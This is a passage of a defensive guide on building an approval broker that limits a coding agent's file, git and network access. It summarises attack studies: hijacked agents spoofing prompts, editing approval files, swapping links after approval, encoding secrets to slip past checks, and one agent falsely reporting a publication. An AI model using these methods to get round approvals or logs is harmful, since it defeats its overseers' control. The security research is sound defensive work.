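For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about these decisions. Most were comfortable with limited, low-risk access but much more reluctant about sensitive data, privileged access, destructive actions and anything outside the task. It would be sensible for Alice to require approval in those cases too.

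### Getting the prompt to Alice

Many coding agents show approval prompts in their own window. A hijacked agent could use that window to show "read README.md" for a request to read .env, or answer the prompt itself. Alice's broker should therefore use a separate program, running under her account:

1. The broker saves the request as pending and gives session A an identifier for it.
2. Alice's program fetches the request over the broker's administrative socket, which the agents can't reach, and shows it to her.
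3. Alice answers, and her program returns the answer over the same socket.
4. Session A sends the request again with the identifier, and the broker checks that Alice's approval covers it.

Session A also mustn't reach the desktop's display server, because it could then draw a window over the prompt. On the older X11 system, it might also send the prompt a keystroke. The launcher already blocks the display server's socket along with the others.

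The stored approvals need the same protection. When Commey ran ZTAC without the agent's sandbox, the agent edited the approval file and approved its own commit.

If Alice closes the window or doesn't answer in time, or if her program sends a malformed reply, the broker should refuse the request, as Anson Biggs recommends.

### What the prompt should show

For session A's request, Alice might see this:

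```
Session A asks to READ:      .env
Requested as:                config.txt (a link to .env)
Repository:                  alice/app
Rule that stopped it:        read  **/.env*  ask
If you allow it:             one read, within 10 minutes

Agent's reason, UNVERIFIED:  "needed for the tests"

[Deny]   [Allow once]
```

Everything above the agent's reason comes from the broker's own checks. The broker should limit the length of the reason and remove line breaks and control characters, so that the agent can't make its text look like another line of the prompt.

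The reason may help Alice judge whether the request fits the task, but it may also lead her to a bad decision. Anthropic hides such explanations from the model that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the reviewing model did worse at catching unauthorised actions when it also saw the agent's messages and the output of its tools. People may react differently, but Alice could have her program hide the reason until she clicks to see it.

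Prompts that show only a command are hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that 31 of the 290 incident reports it analyses involved uninformative prompts. For example, a user who approves `python3 setup.py` permits whatever that script contains. For a write or a commit, Alice's program should show the actual changes.

### GhostApproval

A prompt can also name the wrong file. In July 2026, Wiz's *GhostApproval* described six coding assistants that followed a link in a malicious repository and wrote to a file outside the project. What the user saw varied:

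| What the user saw | Assistants |
|---|---|
| A prompt naming the link, not the file behind it | Claude Code, Cursor, Google Antigravity |
| Buttons to undo or reject the change, after the write | Amazon Q Developer, Windsurf |
| No prompt | Augment |

In Wiz's test of Claude Code, the file the link pointed to appeared in the model's reasoning, but the prompt showed only "project_settings.json". A broker avoids this mismatch by building the prompt from the resolved object. It must not write anything until the user has answered.

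Amazon, Google and Cursor fixed the flaw. Augment and the developer of Windsurf had acknowledged the reports but not announced fixes when Wiz published. Anthropic rejected the report because the user had chosen to trust the directory and then approved the edit. Wiz replied that people can't give meaningful consent if the prompt misleads them. Wiz has the better argument for a broker that assumes the repository is hostile.

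Anthropic later told Wiz that it had added a warning about links in version 2.1.32, nine days before the report. Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected, so the two accounts conflict.

### What an approval covers

An accurate prompt isn't enough if session A can use the approval for something else. The broker must tie each approval to what Alice reviewed. These are the records for her approval of the read and for a commit, which ZTAC also holds for review:

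| Part of the approval | Reading config.txt | Committing a typo fix |
|---|---|---|
| Session | A | A |
| Operation | read | run |
| Full arguments | config.txt | git commit -m "Fix typo" |
| Resolved object | .env, inode 524311 | Session A's repository |
| Repository state | | Current commit and branch, packed references, staged changes |
| Expires after | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Uses | 1 | 1 |

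Staged changes are the changes git will include in the next commit. When session A presents the approval, the broker resolves the request again and compares every part with the record. If anything differs, Alice has to review the new request.

The approval includes the resolved object and the repository state because Commey found two flaws in ZTAC. In one, approvals covered only the request's parameters. A session asked to read cert.txt, a link to a test certificate, and the reviewer approved it. The session then pointed the link at .env, and the old approval still matched. Commey fixed this by adding the resolved object to the approval.

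The other flaw let a session get approval to commit a staged typo fix and then stage a file containing a backdoor, so the commit included both. Commey fixed this by tying the approval to the current commit and the staged changes. Both attacks worked again when he removed the resolved object and repository state from approvals, even though he still required identical parameters.

ZTAC also refuses `git commit -a`, which adds changes from the working files that the reviewer may not have seen. Its record of the repository doesn't cover every branch or any unstaged changes, so an approval for a merge or rebase gives less protection than one for a commit. Alice's broker should resolve the exact commits before it offers merges or rebases.

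Even an exact match can't prevent side effects that start after the check. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) tested Claude Code in a repository with a hook, a script that git runs automatically, which staged more changes during a commit. In 9 of 20 runs, an approved commit included an edit that the approval didn't cover, although nobody had attacked the agent. Wang's prototype defence ties approvals to the agent, session, tool and arguments. It made no statistically significant difference because none of those had changed. Comparing the staged changes before the commit wouldn't help, since the hook runs later. ZTAC prevents this by turning hooks off.

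The ten-minute limit reduces the chance that Alice's reasons for approving have changed by the time session A acts. Because the approval is single-use, session A needs another one to read .env again. The broker should mark an approval as used before performing the operation. If the operation then fails, Alice has to approve it again, which is better than letting session A repeat an operation that may have succeeded.

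The broker and the approval program also need a lock around each update. Otherwise, the program could load the approvals before the broker uses one, then save its old copy and make the used approval available again.

The inode number doesn't show whether someone has edited .env since Alice approved the read, so the approval should also include a hash of the file's contents.

### How carefully people answer

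All of this depends on Alice reading the prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for harmless commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore also tested how often people notice a dangerous command.

A research company had 1,053 paid professional testers use Claude Code in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6%. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

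The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is a plausible cause of the drop, but people who approve quickly also see more prompts, which could explain part of it. The testers weren't risking their own files. Anthropic also published the results to justify making auto mode the default. Alice might refuse more than 13.6% of dangerous commands, but she shouldn't count on noticing every one.

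Code reviews show a similar trend. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes proposed by coding agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on the code fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last tenth.

Approval rates for human-written changes in the same repositories fell over the period, so the reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient. The results fit growing inattention but don't prove it, because the agents may have improved and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of the quality of the agents' code.

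Fewer prompts don't necessarily make people more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

| Who decides | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
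| A model, which refers some actions to the user | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The user's standing rules: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People who wrote standing rules chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions that reached them, compared with 40% among people who decided every action. Part of that gap may arise because anyone who had chosen "never" didn't see a prompt. The actions were also simulated, so nobody lost money or files. Still, the rules helped less than one might expect, because most only postponed the decision. If Alice already knows she would refuse something, she should deny it in the policy.

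### Fewer prompts without wider permission

The easiest way to avoid prompts is to click "always allow", but this often permits much more than the user has reviewed. Anthropic reported that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that allowed some shell commands. Many of these rules allowed any Python or Node.js program, which is almost the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. In 80 of the 290 incident reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, actions had run with automatic approval.

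The scope of a standing permission can also be unclear. Anson Biggs found that "always" in OpenCode applied to every session until the program restarted, although the interface suggested that it covered only one. If Alice's program offers a standing permission, it should show her the exact rule and ask her to confirm it separately. It shouldn't create rules from her past answers, because repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference, as Salerno and colleagues warn.

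A better way to reduce prompts is to allow routine work whose effects the sandbox limits. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) also argues that "always allow" quietly expands what the user trusts, while automatic approval inside a correctly configured sandbox keeps it limited. Alice can let session A edit source files freely, then review the combined changes when it asks to commit. People seem to examine larger decisions more closely, since Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual requests. Some of the rejected plans were presumably poor rather than dangerous, though.

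A reviewing model could also screen requests before they reach Alice. In Anthropic's study, the model blocked 800 dangerous commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked only 6 that the model allowed. But those commands were clearly dangerous, whereas whether session A needs .env depends on what Alice wants. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond the user's wishes, Anthropic's model missed 17%, usually because it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. It blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

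Alice should therefore follow Anson Biggs's rule that a model may make a decision stricter but never more permissive. The model could refuse a suspicious request for .env without interrupting her, but it couldn't approve one.

A hijacked session may send so many requests that Alice stops reading them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), which models a reviewer who tires, finds that referring more actions to that reviewer can make the system less safe. The broker should limit how many requests each session can have waiting, and stop showing a session's prompts after several refusals in a row. Alice should also be able to refuse all requests of one kind for the rest of the session, so the agent can't keep trying small variations.

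*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors. Alice could use this method to check whether she is still paying attention, by having her broker occasionally show her a made-up dangerous request and refuse it whatever she answers.

### The log

If Alice approves something she shouldn't, the log lets her find out what happened. ZTAC writes one record before an allowed operation and another after it. It also writes a record for each request it refuses or holds for review. Each record contains a sequence number, the session, the decision and its reason, the resolved operation, and a hash of the parameters. Alice's broker should also record who answered the prompt and what they chose.

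A hash is a short value computed from data, and any change to the data almost certainly gives a different value. Each record includes the previous record's hash, and the broker signs each record with a private key:

```
hash(n)      = H(record n, hash(n−1))
signature(n) = Sign(broker's private key, hash(n))
```

With shortened, illustrative hashes, part of the log might look like this:

| No. | Record | Previous hash | Own hash |
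|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | Session A may read .env; Alice approved | 9c1f | 5be0 |
| 42 | Session A read .env; succeeded | 5be0 | e73a |
| 43 | Session A may push feature/typo | e73a | 08d4 |
| 44 | Session A pushed feature/typo; succeeded | 08d4 | b216 |

Suppose an attacker gains write access to the log but doesn't have the broker's key:

| Change to the log | How Alice can detect it |
|---|---|
| Editing record 42 | Its hash no longer matches the one in record 43 |
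| Deleting record 42 or moving it | The sequence numbers and hashes no longer line up |
| Editing record 42 and recalculating every later hash | The signatures no longer match |
| Deleting records 43 and 44 | Only by comparing the log with a later hash kept elsewhere |

After the last of these changes, records up to 42 still form a valid log, with correct hashes and signatures. Alice can detect the loss only if she has a copy of hash 08d4 or b216 where the attacker can't change it. ZTAC gives each session the hash and signature of its records as a receipt, but an attacker who has hijacked a session has no reason to show her the receipt for a push they want to hide. Her broker should regularly send the latest hash to another machine. If it does so once a minute, an attacker could still remove up to a minute of records unnoticed.

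An attacker who takes over the broker can use its key to sign false records. The hashes already on the other machine would still expose changes to older records, but nothing in the log would reveal that a new record was false.

Logging can also fail, for example when the disk is full. If ZTAC can't write the first record, it doesn't perform the operation. A hostile session could fill the disk with records until the broker refuses everyone's requests, so Alice should limit how many requests each session can make.

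If ZTAC can't write the second record, it reports the failure but can't undo the operation. So if record 43 exists without record 44, the push may have happened, and Alice would have to check the code server.

The same gap can appear after a power cut, because an operating system may hold new records in memory before writing them to disk. ZTAC can wait for each record to reach the disk, but Commey left this setting off in his measurements. For pushes and database restarts, Alice should have the broker act only after the first record is on disk.

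When ZTAC starts, it checks the whole log and adds nothing to it if it is damaged. In that case, Alice should keep the log as evidence, compare it with the hashes on the other machine, and start a new log only after she knows what happened.

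## Testing a broker and measuring its cost

A broker can work correctly in everyday use and still have a flaw that only a hostile caller would trigger, so Alice should attack it herself before she relies on it. She can do this on a copy of her setup, with made-up passwords and a disposable database.

### Checking what happened

Each test should check the files, servers and database that the request could have changed, because either the broker's or the agent's reply may be wrong. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) ran a coding agent whose network requests went through a program on the host, much as they would through a broker. In four runs, the program refused to send the agent's status report. Each time, the agent claimed to have published it, but the server had received nothing.

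To detect leaks, Alice can put a unique made-up password in .env and search for it in everything session A receives or sends. Searching only for the exact text can miss encoded copies. In another of Singh and Srinivasa's experiments, the original check found the secret in five encoded messages, and further decoding found it in three more.

Alice should also check that each test can fail, by running it with the relevant check turned off and confirming that the attack succeeds. One of Singh and Srinivasa's attacks was meant to make the agent change a protected file, but the agent didn't change it even without any protection, so the file's survival under protection didn't show that the protection worked. If a test breaks down halfway, Alice should count it as invalid and repeat it.

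### An acceptance test

These tests follow the order in which the broker handles a request, except the last, which does not use the broker. Session A is allowed to restart the database and session B is not, so an unwanted restart shows that the broker misidentified the session.

| Test | Expected result | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A program under an unknown UID asks for a restart | Refusal | When the database last started |
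| 2. A caller asks for a restart and exits while the broker is looking it up | Refusal | When the database last started |
| 3. Session B opens a connection and hands it to session A, which asks for a restart | Refusal, because B opened the connection | When the database last started |
| 4. After the broker restarts, someone resends a restart request that it has already carried out | Refusal | That the database restarted only once |
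| 5. Session B asks for a restart, giving session A's name | Refusal | When the database last started |
| 6. Session A asks for a harmless file, and the name leads to .env after the broker's check | Refusal, or the harmless file's contents | Whether the made-up password appears in the reply |
| 7. Session A tries to read .env, use the network, signal the broker and edit the log directly | The kernel refuses every attempt | File hashes, a test server's records and the broker's process |

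Before test 1, Alice should temporarily add a test account to group 1600. Otherwise, the permissions on the socket's directory would normally stop the account from connecting, and the broker's own UID check would never run. According to its source code on docs.rs, *runtimo-daemon 0.7.2* refuses any caller whose UID differs from the service's own, so it should pass this test. But if both sessions ran under that UID, the check would accept both, and only test 5 would detect the problem.

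Tests 2 and 6 depend on timing. A special build of the broker can pause at the right moment and continue only after the caller has exited or the link has changed. Otherwise, the broker might pass only because the change came too late. Thrum would fail test 2 because it falls back on the agent ID in the request. A broker that identifies sessions by UID or socket may not need the lookup, in which case it can safely accept the request.

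In test 3, a broker that uses signatures should decide whether to allow the request based on the key that signed it. Alice should also list session B's open file descriptors just after launch, to catch any connection it inherited from session A.

For test 4, the session's clock should run slightly fast, within the broker's tolerance, so that the broker can detect the copy only by checking its replay log. A broker without signed requests has no nonces to check, so Alice should instead try to reuse an approval after the restart.

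She should repeat test 5 from a child process and from a renamed copy of Python. *Connection Escrow*, a 2026 paper on a system that holds an agent's network connections until a separate program approves them, includes both variations. The system identifies callers by control group, and it still attributed these connections to the right group of containers.

Test 7 should use a server that Alice knows is running, so that she doesn't mistake a dead server for a blocked connection. She should repeat the whole series whenever she changes the kernel, the launcher or the broker.

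### ZTAC's 74 attacks

Commey tested ZTAC in much the same way, but on a larger scale. The setup had two sessions on a Mac, one hostile and one a victim. The hostile session worked in a small Python project whose .env file held a database password and an access key. Every secret was a unique string, and local test servers recorded every request.

After each attack, a program checked whether the attacker had reached the goal, for example by looking for a secret in a server's records or a new commit in the repository. When an attack planted a repository or an interpreter for later use, the program ran the relevant command outside the sandbox, as a developer would.

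The attacks were scripts, because Commey assumes that the attacker already controls the model. They therefore tested the broker's checks directly, without depending on whether a prompt injection worked. Commey ran them against five configurations:

- **Direct access:** the agent's requests run without any checks.
- **Allowlist:** the software checks the text of paths and compares programs, git subcommands and hosts with lists.
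- **Allowlist and command sandbox:** programs that the agent starts also run in a sandbox. They can write only to the workspace and a temporary directory, and can't use the network.
- **Broker only:** ZTAC makes all its usual checks, but the agent's own process is unconfined.
- **Full ZTAC:** the agent is confined too.

The table gives the number of successful attacks of each type.

| Type of attack | Total | Direct access | Allowlist | Allowlist and sandbox | Broker only | Full ZTAC |
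|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 15 | 15 | 11 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Running programs | 21 | 21 | 18 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Files that other tools run later | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Network | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Request protocol | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Approvals | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Acting without the broker | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| **All** | **74** | **74** | **66** | **56** | **12** | **2** |
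| Held for review | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 14 |

All 74 attacks succeeded with direct access, which confirms that each one works when nothing stops it. The command sandbox stopped ten more attacks than the allowlist alone, but programs inside it could still read any file the user could read, and it did not restrict the agent's own process.

When the agent was not confined, all ten attacks designed to bypass the broker succeeded. The agent's actions included reading an SSH key, truncating the log and opening its own network connections.

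Full ZTAC blocked 58 attacks and held 14 for a reviewer. Nobody answered those 14 requests during the trial, so they count as neither successful nor blocked. When Commey removed the approval requirement, 13 of the 14 succeeded. The figure of 2 losses therefore depends on the reviewer refusing every harmful request. In Anthropic's study, the testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

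Ten of the attacks reproduced publicly disclosed incidents with real coding agents. The allowlist alone stopped none of these, and the allowlist with the command sandbox stopped four. ZTAC blocked seven and held the other three for review.

### Secrets in permitted traffic

Both successful attacks on full ZTAC sent an access key to a server that the policy allowed. One encoded the key in Base64, a common way of writing data as text, and the other split it across two requests. ZTAC searches the address, headers and body of each outgoing request for known key formats, but none of these requests contained a recognisable key. A better search might catch both attacks, but an agent can encode a secret in many other ways.

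Singh and Srinivasa measured the same weakness with a working model. These are the results from their largest set of runs, in which they planted a made-up secret and hid malicious instructions in files that the agent would read:

| Protection | Attack runs with harm | Ordinary runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox without network access | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Guard and sandbox, with the host sending approved requests | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
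| The same, with a search for lines from the secret file | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

The sandbox prevented the leaks but also caused every task that needed the network to fail. Letting the host send approved requests made those tasks work again, but the host also sent out secrets because it checked only where a request was going. Searching for complete lines from the secret file still missed two leaks, both in the same task, because the agent had sent the secret's value without the variable name in front of it.

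A stricter rule can work when the agent needs to send very little. In a smaller experiment, Singh and Srinivasa allowed only a fixed status message. The first version blocked both attacks but also refused both legitimate reports, because the agent had written the characters `\n` in place of a line break. A second version accepted either form, which let both reports through and still blocked both attacks. Alice's broker could avoid the formatting problem by writing the message itself after session A chooses from a few statuses.

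This doesn't help with source code, which can contain almost anything. If Alice lets session A read .env, the session can encode the passwords in a commit and push it to feature/typo, where anyone with access to the repository can read them. The agent can also leak the passwords through permitted requests to the model provider, because it chooses the text it sends even if the broker adds the API key.

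Commey suggests two remedies. The broker could track how secret data flows into outgoing requests, or the policy could ensure that no session has both sensitive data and a way to send it out. The second is easier to build but can stop legitimate work. Singh and Srinivasa tried a rule that blocked web requests and shell commands once the agent had read a secret file. It prevented all leaks in six attack runs, but in the ordinary runs it also refused all ten attempts to use the web or the shell after such a read.

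Alice should therefore treat permission to read .env as permission to send its contents anywhere session A can send data. If the agent needs a password just for tests, she can give it one that only works on a disposable database.

### Removing one defence at a time

To find out what each defence contributes, Commey removed them from full ZTAC and ran the attacks again. These are the most informative results, including the broker-only configuration:

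| What was missing | Additional successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Approval requirement | 18 |
| Agent's sandbox | 10 |
| Path rules in the sandbox for started programs | 7 |
| Decisions based on the resolved object | 5 |
| Sandbox for started programs | 2 |
| Checks on git's options and settings | 1 |
| Both the program sandbox and the git checks | 5 |
| Opening paths without following links | 0 |
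| Ban on starting further processes | 0 |
| Both the safe opening and the process ban | 1 |

The program sandbox and the git checks block some of the same attacks. Removing both let five more attacks succeed, while removing each separately let through only three in total.

Either of the two defences with zeros is enough to stop a background process from swapping a directory for a link after the broker's check, so the zeros don't mean that Alice can leave out both. Commey repeated this attack ten times per configuration. It succeeded every time with both defences missing and never with at least one in place. Alice's broker may have to let build tools start other processes, and then opening paths safely becomes essential.

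The counts depend on how many attacks of each type Commey wrote, so they don't rank the defences by importance. The approval requirement stops 18 attacks partly because the suite includes many ways to request .env.

### How much work the agent can still do

A broker that refused everything would stop all 74 attacks, so Commey also tested the broker on ordinary development work. A simulated reviewer approved every request that needed approval.

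| Configuration | Operations completed | Approval prompts | Workflows completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access | 46 of 46 | 0 | 7 of 7 |
| Allowlist, with or without the sandbox | 46 of 46 | 0 | 7 of 7 |
| ZTAC, with or without the agent's sandbox | 43 of 46 | 8 | 4 of 7 |

An operation was a single step, such as editing a file or running a test. A workflow combined several steps and failed if any of them did. The workflow results are worse but probably closer to what Alice would notice, because a session that can't build the project is of little use even if most of its other requests succeed.

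The three failed workflows involved a build that starts other processes, a Python virtual environment, and `git commit -a`. The `git commit -a` failure has an easy workaround, since the agent can stage its changes before committing, but builds are harder to allow safely.

Confining the agent itself didn't reduce the number of completed operations or workflows. Removing ZTAC's sandbox for started programs forced the broker to refuse Python altogether, so it completed only 35 operations.

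These tests still used scripts. A real agent might find another way to finish after a refusal, or it might waste time retrying. *Permission Denied* (2026) describes Boundary-Bench, which measures this by adding operating-system restrictions to an existing set of coding tasks without telling the agent, then comparing success and cost with unrestricted runs. Alice could do the same with a few tasks from her own repository.

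*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) tested a broker of the same name on a real agent. The broker checks system calls before the kernel carries them out. Fixed rules and earlier decisions settle many of the calls, and a second language model judges the rest. The broker reduced the success rate of 340 attacks from 99.41% to 10.59%. When there were no attacks, the agent solved 72.94% of its tasks with the broker and 71.47% without it.

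AgentBouncer therefore interfered with ordinary work much less than ZTAC did, but it let through a larger share of attacks. The two attack rates aren't directly comparable, because Joos and Pradel used different attacks and trusted the agent's own software, which Commey assumes the attacker controls.

### The time each request takes

Commey measured these median times, in milliseconds:

| Operation | Direct | Through ZTAC | Added |
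|---|---|---|---|
| Empty request | | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Reading a file | 0.011 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Running `echo` | 0.541 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| Running `git status` | 2.5 | 12.0 | 9.5 |
| Running Python | 8.0 | 26.4 | 18.4 |

For an empty request, authentication took about 3.6 milliseconds, mostly because ZTAC waits for the replay record to reach the disk. Resolving the request and applying the policy took 0.012 milliseconds. The rest of ZTAC's work took about 0.2 milliseconds, close to the delay CapSeal added. If Alice identifies sessions by UID and doesn't use signed requests, her broker doesn't need the replay log.

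Suppose session A reads 500 files and starts 60 programs through ZTAC:

- 500 reads × 4.0 ms = 2.0 s
- 60 program starts × 8.5 to 18.4 ms ≈ 0.5 to 1.1 s
- Total: about 2.5 to 3.1 s

If each of the 560 operations followed a separate model call of at least a tenth of a second, the calls would take at least 56 seconds, so Alice would hardly notice the broker's three seconds. Reading a single approval prompt carefully may take her longer than the broker adds in the whole session.

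Other designs add more delay. AgentBouncer added an average of 47 seconds per task. Abdollahi and colleagues report that Airlock, which puts the agent in its own virtual machine, raised the average time for a local tool call from 1.04 to 1.28 seconds. That 0.24-second increase is much larger than ZTAC's delay for starting a program, although the hardware and tasks were different.

ZTAC could become slow when many sessions share it. One client completed about 200 small reads a second, but up to 16 clients together reached only about 300, because the broker handles one request at a time. Alice should therefore measure her broker with several busy sessions and record the slowest requests as well as the median.

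### How far the results apply

ZTAC's results come from a preprint whose only author, Commey, designed both the system and the attacks. Commey fixed eight flaws found during this work, so the final score partly reflects attacks that the system was adapted to stop. Commey has published the code and raw results, so others can repeat the trial on a Mac.

An attacker who knows a method that works can use it every time, so failing to stop 2 of 74 attacks doesn't mean that an attacker has a 2.7% chance of success. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026), which repeated each of five attacks 100 times, similarly warns that its results describe only the tested attacks and don't estimate the chance of detecting others.

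The trial also used one small Python project on macOS. In a large repository, ZTAC's search for hard links would slow program startup. The allowlist and sandbox configurations imitate commercial products, so their scores don't show how any particular product would perform.

For Alice, the most important gap is that ZTAC identifies callers by signatures instead of SO_PEERCRED. Its five protocol attacks therefore don't cover stale credentials, reused PIDs or callers that exit during a lookup.

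Nobody appears to have published an independent trial of a broker that relies on peer credentials. Thrum's developers describe their own checks. So do the developers of a service that signs records of agents' actions, in pkg.go.dev's *agent-receipts-daemon* (2026). Hands-on tests of agent sandboxes also seem to be rare. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the head of the software company Coder discusses a project that scored 26 products, nearly all from their documentation.

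The closest published evidence is probably *Connection Escrow*, which relies on the kernel's record of a caller's control group. It passed all 36 checks on one version of the system and all 33 that applied to another. But its developers ran these tests themselves, and it controls network connections, not requests over a Unix domain socket. So Alice's acceptance test will be her main evidence that her broker identifies callers correctly.
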